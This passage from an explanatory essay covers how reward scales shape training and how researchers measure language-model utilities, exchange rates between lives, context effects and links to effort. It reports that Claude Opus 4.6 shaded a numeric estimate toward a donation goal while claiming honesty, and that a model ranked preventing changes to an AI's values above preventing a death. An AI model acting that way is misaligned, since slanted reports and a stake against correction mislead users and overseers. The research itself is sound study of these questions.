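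Averaging several reward models has the same problem, since the model with the widest spread of scores has the most influence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tests a more cautious method that uses the lowest score any of the models gives. This protects against a language model that exploits one reward model's mistakes, but it requires the reward models to share a zero as well as a unit. Suppose one model scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 0 and 2. The lowest scores are 0 and 1, so the second response wins. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores leaves all its comparisons the same, but the lowest scores become 3 and 1, so the first response wins.

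In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) set the zero point of each score at the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They then convert the difference between a response's score and the reference's into the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference. If the criteria are independent, adding these logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on every criterion. Suppose one response is 5 points better than the reference on helpfulness and 3 points worse on safety, and another is half a point better on both. Adding the differences directly favours the first response, with a total of 2 against 1. The new method favours the second, because it has a 39% chance of beating the reference on both criteria, while the first has only a 5% chance. The sum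 then has a clear meaning, but the result depends on which response serves as the reference.

The scale of a single reward model's scores also matters when another term in training has a fixed size. In the earlier example, with rewards of 3 and 1 and a weight λ of 2 on the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the better response had a probability of 73%. If we double the rewards and leave λ alone, it rises to 88%, and if we multiply them by ten, it exceeds 99.99%. Doubling both the rewards and λ changes nothing. The ratio of the rewards to λ is therefore a fact about the training run, although neither number means much alone. The same holds when λ is the weight on a bonus for random behaviour, in which case λ is often called the temperature. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes rescaling reward scores partly to keep them in balance with the penalty.

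Some training methods remove the unit of reward altogether. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues (2024) had a model write a group of responses to each prompt, subtracted the group's average reward from each reward, and divided by the group's standard deviation. Doubling every reward then makes no difference. But a pair of responses with rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 has the same effect on training as a pair with rewards of 1 and 0. In effect, the method normalises the variance separately for each prompt, so it discards any information about which prompts matter more.

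### Whether a negative reward is bad for the system

Subtracting the average can also change the sign of a reward, so in methods that do this, the original sign doesn't show whether training encourages or discourages a response. If two responses earn 3 and 1, the average is 2, and the reward of 1 becomes −1. Training then makes that response less likely, even though its original reward was positive. If the rewards are −1 and −3, training makes the response that earned −1 more likely.

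In other methods, the sign of the reward matters. Mnih and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system on Atari games after capping positive rewards at 1 and negative rewards at −1. Subtracting 5 from every reward before capping would have turned a gain of 3 points into a reward of −1, the largest punishment possible.

Where zero lies also matters when a system can end its task, since adding a constant to the reward for every step can change whether it does better to stop or continue. This is because people usually assume that the system earns 0 after it stops. If it instead earned −2 per step for ever after stopping, a system earning −1 per step would do better to continue. The system's choice shows how its situation compares with stopping, which may not show whether the situation is good or bad.

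The position of zero matters to anyone who thinks AI systems might have welfare and wants to total it. A thousand copies of a system with a welfare of −0.1 each would lower the total by 100, which is a reason not to run them. If we add 0.2 to every figure, the copies raise the total by 100 instead. We therefore need a meaningful zero to decide how many systems to create, though not to choose between two options for systems that already exist.

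Daswani and Leike (2015) proposed a measure with a less arbitrary zero in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They identify a system's happiness with its prediction error, meaning how much better or worse things go than it expected:

happiness = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step, and V(s) is the system's estimate of its return from state s. The formula is a case of potential shaping in which the system's estimates are the potentials. In the two-route task, a system that knows the rewards therefore has a happiness of 0 on every correct step. If it had expected only 5 for finishing from B, its happiness on that step would be 3.

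Adding 10 to every reward in an endless task makes the system happier at first. Once it has learned the new rewards, each of its estimates is higher by 10/(1 − γ). These increases offset the extra 10, so its happiness is what it would have been without the change. Doubling every reward eventually doubles its happiness, so the size of its happiness depends on the unit of reward, but the sign does not. Potential shaping makes no difference once the estimates have adjusted, because the estimate for each state falls by that state's potential, which cancels the shaping reward.

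Research on people gives this idea some support. Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked people how happy they were during a gambling game. Their answers depended on their recent expectations and on how the results compared with those expectations, not on their total winnings.

Daswani and Leike's definition sets happiness to 0 when things go as expected. A system that correctly expects to lose 100 at every step therefore has the same happiness as one that correctly expects to gain 100. This is implausible as an account of welfare, because few people would say that someone in constant, predictable pain is doing as well as someone in constant, predictable comfort. The definition seems to put zero in the wrong place for deciding whether a life is good.

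Later discussions of AI welfare have considered more than reward. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) urges companies to assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency. Reward would be a poor guide to a language model's welfare in any case, because it is normally part of training and plays no role in an ordinary conversation with a user.

A difference between good and bad might still show up in a model's choices. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues had language models play a game for points. In some versions the highest-scoring option came with a stated amount of pain, and in others a lower-scoring option came with a stated amount of pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 gave up points to avoid pain, however mild, but tended to choose points over pleasure, however intense.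 These two models evidently did not treat pain and pleasure as just opposite directions on one scale. But they may have learned this asymmetry from human writing, and a description of pain in a prompt is not a negative reward.

In 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. If a model ends a conversation, that is evidence that it prefers stopping to continuing. To conclude that the conversation was bad for the model, one also has to assume that stopping is neutral for it.

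## Whether values measured in language models survive a change of measurement

A model that ends an abusive conversation reveals one preference. To learn about many preferences, researchers give a model thousands of hypothetical choices and fit a utility function to its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They reported that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To judge whether that is a fact about GPT-4o, we need to know how they calculated the figure and whether another reasonable way of asking would give a similar one.

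### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave the model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the letter as an answer. They asked most questions ten times, in both orders, because models answer partly at random and may favour one letter. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about next, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had so far appeared in few comparisons.

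They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability that the language model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ turns the gap between the means, divided by the combined spread, into a probability. A ratio of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

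As with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, the zero and the unit are conventions. The probabilities stay the same if we add a constant to every mean, or multiply every mean and every spread by the same positive number. These changes preserve orderings, points of indifference and ratios of differences, but not a claim that the model values a car three times as much as a kayak. A forum post, *do llms have stable preferences*, gives opting out of a task a rating of 0, so a task with twice the rating of another is twice as far above opting out.

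The same problem can arise when researchers compare models. Mazeika and colleagues report that more capable models have more similar utilities, as measured by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and −1 for exact opposites, but it depends on where the zero of each utility scale is set. If one model has utilities of 1, 0 and −1 for three outcomes and another has −1, 0 and 1, their similarity is −1. Adding 10 to all six numbers raises it to 0.99, although the two models still rank the outcomes in opposite orders. This problem doesn't arise if each model's utilities average zero, because cosine similarity then equals the ordinary correlation.

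Like the noisy comparisons described earlier, the ratios of utility differences rest on the assumption that the model chooses less consistently between outcomes that are closer in utility. Measuring the differences with lotteries might give different ratios.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the gaps between fitted utilities are meaningful by including lotteries among the outcomes, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility fitted to a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results, which is good evidence that the gaps are meaningful. But the difference between those two values is measured on each model's utility scale, so comparing it across models assumes that their utilities are equally spread out.

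### What coherence does and doesn't establish

No utility function can represent circular preferences, which a model that answered by tossing coins would have in a quarter of all triplets of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable, falling below 1% in the largest. The utilities fitted to more capable models also better predicted preferences that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

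Later work has confirmed the trend. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models that had to carry out whichever task they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, gave GPT-5.1 all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios and found no cycles in 99.78% of the sampled triplets.

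Random answers could not produce this, but rules that have nothing to do with values could. A model that always picked the longer description, for example, would never produce a cycle. As a control in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to put names in alphabetical order, and the models did so almost perfectly. That order was unrelated to the models' preferences, so alphabetical habit does not explain those preferences. But the control also shows that models can apply an arbitrary standard very consistently when asked. Coherent answers to one question are evidence of a consistent standard for that question, which may not guide the model elsewhere.

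### How many lives equal one

To compute exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same good, such as 10 or 100 lives saved in one country. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities of each good X:

U(N units of X) = aₓ ln N + bₓ

The constant aₓ measures how much the model cares about quantity, and bₓ is the utility of a single unit. They dropped goods that the curve fitted badly. N units of X are then worth M units of Y when the two utilities are equal, which gives:

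ln M = (aₓ ln N + bₓ − bᵧ) / aᵧ

If we change the zero of the utility scale, the same amount is added to both b's and cancels. If we change the unit, the top and bottom of the fraction are multiplied by the same factor. The exchange rate therefore stays the same under both changes, unlike a claim that one thing is valued "three times as much" as another. The rate is a point of indifference, and a claim about it can be true or false.

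But the rate also depends on the curve. Suppose one life in country X has a utility of 0.5, one life in country Y has 0, and ten lives in Y have 1. A logarithmic curve through the two points for Y gives a rate of 3.2 lives in Y for one in X, while a straight line through the same points gives 5.5. Asking about more quantities would help choose between the curves. Mazeika and colleagues found that the logarithmic one fitted GPT-4o's utilities closely.

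Even with the right curve, there may be no single exchange rate between lives in X and lives in Y. Suppose the utility of N lives is 1 + log₁₀ N in X and 2 log₁₀ N in Y, so utility rises faster with the number of lives in Y. One life in X is then worth 3.2 lives in Y, but 100 lives in X are worth only 32 in Y. The model seems to favour X when few lives are at stake and Y when many are.

A high exchange rate may also come from the model being insensitive to the number of lives, rather than from a strong preference between countries. Suppose a model picks Japanese lives over an equal number of American lives 68% of the time, and that all the spreads are equal. If it also picks ten lives over one in the same country only 68% of the time, the exchange rate is ten to one. If it picks ten lives over one 99% of the time, the rate is about 1.6 to one, even though the bias between the countries is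 the same. "GPT-4o values a Japanese life ten times as much as an American one" makes the bias sound enormous, but the figure would be equally correct for a model with a mild bias whose choices barely depended on the number of lives saved.

### Allowing the model to have no preference

A forced choice prevents a model from expressing indifference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the effect of this by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, it favoured lives in some countries over lives in others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

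This result weakens but doesn't refute the claim that GPT-4o values some lives more than others. Companies train models to express impartiality about nationality, so a trained neutral answer may hide a bias that appears when the model has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the same model may deny such preferences if asked directly. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings rather than computing exchange rates. A better test would keep the neutral option but make the numbers unequal. A model that values all lives equally should save two Americans rather than one Japanese person, whereas a model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives should not.

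When Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. With $10,000 it took the money in either order, and with $1,000 it took the car. They conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference, and that averaging over both orders correctly turns such answers into a 50–50 split. They also show that averaging makes the fitted utilities predict held-out preferences much better for a wide range of models.

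That is a good defence of averaging, and it explains why the other answers can still be meaningful when a model prefers one letter. It also makes exchange rates less exact. If GPT-4o answers "A" for every amount between, say, $2,000 and $6,000, no particular sum is the car's price, and any single figure in that range comes from the fitted curve.

The order of the options affects some models more than others. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's bias towards a position as part of their fit, and found large biases in several. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated what models would pay for features by giving them pairs of options. For three larger models, the estimates were similar when the options were swapped, though some bias remained. Smaller models had so much order bias that the researchers couldn't fit a statistical model to their choices.

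### Why stable rankings can have unstable prices

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the wording, punctuation, option labels and language of their questions, and placed the questions in the middle of long programming tasks. For GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from different versions of the questions correlated strongly. Other researchers have found large effects from seemingly similar changes. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answers to survey questions, or asked for a number instead of a full answer, the responses often shifted by more than the typical difference between the people of different countries. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much money a user should accept for putting up with an inconvenience. Asking in a language other than English nearly always raised the amount, sometimes by a factor of up to a hundred.

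These findings are more compatible than they look. Most pairs in a list that includes both a kayak and an asteroid impact are easy to rank, so the correlation stays high even if outcomes of similar value change places. Exchange rates can change much more than the correlation does. In the example where the model picks ten lives over one 68% of the time, moving the curve for one country by 0.47 multiplies its exchange rate by ten. Utilities in Mazeika and colleagues' study ranged from about −3 to 3, so shifting a few outcomes in such a list by 0.47 would hardly affect the correlation.

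Checking whether two ways of asking for a price give consistent answers is a stricter test. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes a user's tastes to a model and asks for the most the user would pay for each item. It also asks how much the price of one item would have to change to make the user indifferent between two offers. If a lamp is worth $40 to the user and a chair $60, and both cost the same, the chair's price should have to rise by $20 to make the user indifferent. As the title says, the model's judgements were not self-consistent. They were about someone else's preferences, but the same check would work for a model's own.

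### Changing what the question is for

The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* changed the form of the question but not its purpose. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the purpose by asking five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no stated task. The models reasoned for up to 768 tokens (pieces of text) before choosing. The two experiments, one on countries and one on utilities, collected more than 1.2 million choices.

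In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as life expectancy and how interesting their culture is. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether each change of task altered a model's choices about a trait by more than chance would explain, and found that it did in 37% of cases. The figure was also 37% for Llama-3.3-70B alone. That model's choices changed significantly in only 10% of cases when they paraphrased the questions and 5% when they changed the randomness settings. So sensitivity to wording doesn't fully explain the effect of context.

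The second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes. The overall order was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Yet 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Rankings of world events such as nuclear war were the most stable, while those of outcomes involving animals, human lives and the model's own survival changed more. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other contexts.

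Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate was 2.47 times as high in the context with the highest rate as in the one with the lowest. They calculate this rate by setting the utility of "no change" to 0 and dividing one outcome's mean utility by another's, so it is not the number of lives that equal one life. A change of scale does not affect the rate, because it compares two distances from the same reference point. But if an outcome is only slightly better than no change, moving its utility from 0.1 to 0.25 changes its ratios by a factor of 2.5. And the highest of five noisy measurements always exceeds the lowest, so part of the 2.47 would appear even if context had no effect.

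When they divided by the utility of $1 million or $100 million, the median ratio for outcomes changed by a factor of about 1.9 to 2.1, depending on the sum. They describe the result for human lives as a near doubling of a life's monetary value. That follows only if utility rises in proportion to money. If utility is logarithmic in money, the change in dollars could be far larger.

It is also unclear whether the models' preferences changed or only their interpretation of the task. A columnist may choose different examples for a newspaper than for a teenage audience while caring about the same things. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in preference from changes in the model's estimate of what the user expects. But they have a strong case against treating the version with no stated task as neutral, as earlier studies did. In the utility experiment, only the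 Reddit post produced rankings that differed more from those in the other contexts. A bare question with two options is therefore one more context, and an unusual one for a system that people mostly use to get work done.

### Whether the preferred outcome improves the work

If a model has a real preference for an outcome, it should try harder when good work would bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first measured each model's utilities for saving the lives of people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

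The models then did four kinds of writing: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and for the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome went with it. The researchers ran the same kind of contest with other differences between the prompts:

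| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure, from 8,400 comparisons, is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could do better work, since a direct appeal improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

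The effect of the appeal shows that the models weren't already doing their best. A utility maximiser that valued saving any lives would have done its best for both outcomes, provided it could improve its work without giving anything up, because either outcome would be better than nothing. Zhou and Ackerman also found no improvement when they compared preferred outcomes with no outcome at all. Another objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. They did respond to the stated consequence, since they did worse work when the outcome was harmful, though perhaps only because training has taught them to hold back when a prompt mentions harm.

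Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found a similar divide within one study. They measured five models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations, both by pairwise choices and by asking for a complete ranking, and the two sets of results correlated at about 0.91. In separate conversations, the models' advice on where a user should donate followed these preferences almost perfectly. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low. But when a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no effect. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences made no detectable difference.

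Asking which charity someone should support is close to asking which charity is better, so it isn't surprising that the answers match. In both studies, the measured utilities predict a model's judgements much better than its effort. One can use them with some confidence to predict what advice a model will give, but they are poor evidence that the model will work towards the outcomes it ranks highest.

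### Priorities that models act on and priorities they name

Researchers can also infer a model's priorities from its decisions and compare them with the priorities it reports. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four families of models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, both with and without extended reasoning. Each option had a low, medium or high level of each of four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, and neither option was better in every way. The researchers estimated a weight for each attribute from 400 problems for each subject, then used the weights to predict the choices in 100 new problems.

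The weights predicted the models' choices correctly 80% of the time, so the models weighed the attributes fairly consistently. But the attribute a model named as most important for its choice matched the one the weights identified in only 61% of cases. Asking the model afresh to score how decisive each attribute was gave almost the same figure. Neither match rate means much without a baseline. At most three attributes can favour the chosen option, so a model that named one of those at random would match at least a third of the time whenever the weights predicted its choice correctly.

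Some of the mismatches may also come from how the question is worded. Suppose safety has a weight of 1.2 and efficacy a weight of 0.7, and the chosen drug is one level better on safety and two levels better on efficacy. Safety then contributes 1.2 to the choice and efficacy 1.4, so Freedman and Toni's method identifies efficacy. A model that answered "safety" would be naming the attribute it generally weights more, which is a reasonable reading of "most important". The method also assumes that moving from low to medium matters as much as moving from medium to high. If the second step on efficacy were worth less than the first, safety might contribute more than efficacy.

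Other gaps are harder to dismiss. In one example from *Alignment Revisited* (2025), changing the person making a dating decision from a man to a woman led a model to put financial success ahead of physical attractiveness, but its explanation never mentioned gender. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences models show in standard one-off questions with those inferred from strategic games. In the questions, the models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment than they did in the games.

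The clearest divergence comes from Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told it that a good cause would receive money if the answer was below 40 million. In the published example, the summary of its reasoning shows the estimate falling from 54 million to 36 million, alongside repeated statements that the answer is honest. Betley and colleagues also found, in an exploratory test, that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman's models made no such extra effort, perhaps because their preferred outcome was a distant prize, whereas in the transfer test it was the task itself.

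### No value, several values or a poor instrument

One explanation for unstable results is that the model has no value of the kind being measured. Khan and colleagues lean this way, describing the answers as largely constructed in response to a particular way of asking. The evidence on preferences between nationalities fits this explanation. Those preferences disappeared when GPT-4o could answer neutrally, and in other models they did not improve the work. But the answers are not random, since *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about Zhou and Ackerman's study, reports that newer models again rated people from sub-Saharan Africa above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims above Christians. Something must produce similar rankings in different models, though it may only be a shared habit of association that decides the answer when nothing else does. A constructivist would count that habit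 as a real disposition, but a much narrower one than the phrase "values some lives more than others" suggests.

Another explanation is that a model has different values in different contexts. If so, the shifts should be orderly, and many are. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, all five models rated countries of the Global South more favourably when writing a video script than on average. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what someone would tell a friend about a disappointing cake, then fitted weights for being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. The weights moved in the expected direction when the prompt asked for one of these goals. Gilg and colleagues prompted one model to play different characters, and these had different preferences even though they shared some internal machinery.

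Sometimes an apparent change in a model's values disappears when the values are described better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models associated their own developer with good qualities more than they did a competitor. When a single added line identified a model as the competitor's, it favoured the competitor instead. If the preference is described as a liking for whichever company the model believes made it, rather than for a particular company such as OpenAI, it stays the same throughout and only the belief changes.

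The danger of this kind of repair is that if we treat every context as creating new outcomes, we can fit a utility function to any set of answers, just as we could for the man with circular holiday plans. Researchers who claim that a model has one set of values for news articles and another for video scripts should therefore show that utilities fitted to some news articles predict its choices in others.

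The tests themselves may also be flawed. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that studies which found a gap between models' descriptions of themselves and their behaviour mostly asked about broad personality traits, which predict specific actions only weakly even in people. Questions about a specific intention in a matching context predict human behaviour much better, so they are a fairer test of a model. People's moral judgements also change with the order and wording of questions, so the same sensitivity in a model doesn't prove that it has no values. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that nobody has settled whether these effects are larger in language models.

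We trust thermometers partly because mercury, alcohol and electrical ones agree. A language model's broad preferences meet this criterion fairly well, since pairwise choices, complete rankings and donation advice largely agree. Its exchange rates between lives agree much less across methods, and most tests so far have found no link between its preferences and its effort. The fitted utilities most plausibly describe a standard the model applies when asked to judge, with a broad order that holds across many settings and details that depend on the setting.

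More capable models will not necessarily be easier to measure. Their preferences form fewer cycles, but in both of Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, the preferences of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed least with context, and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but as models become more capable, their preferences may well become more coherent within each context while varying more between contexts.
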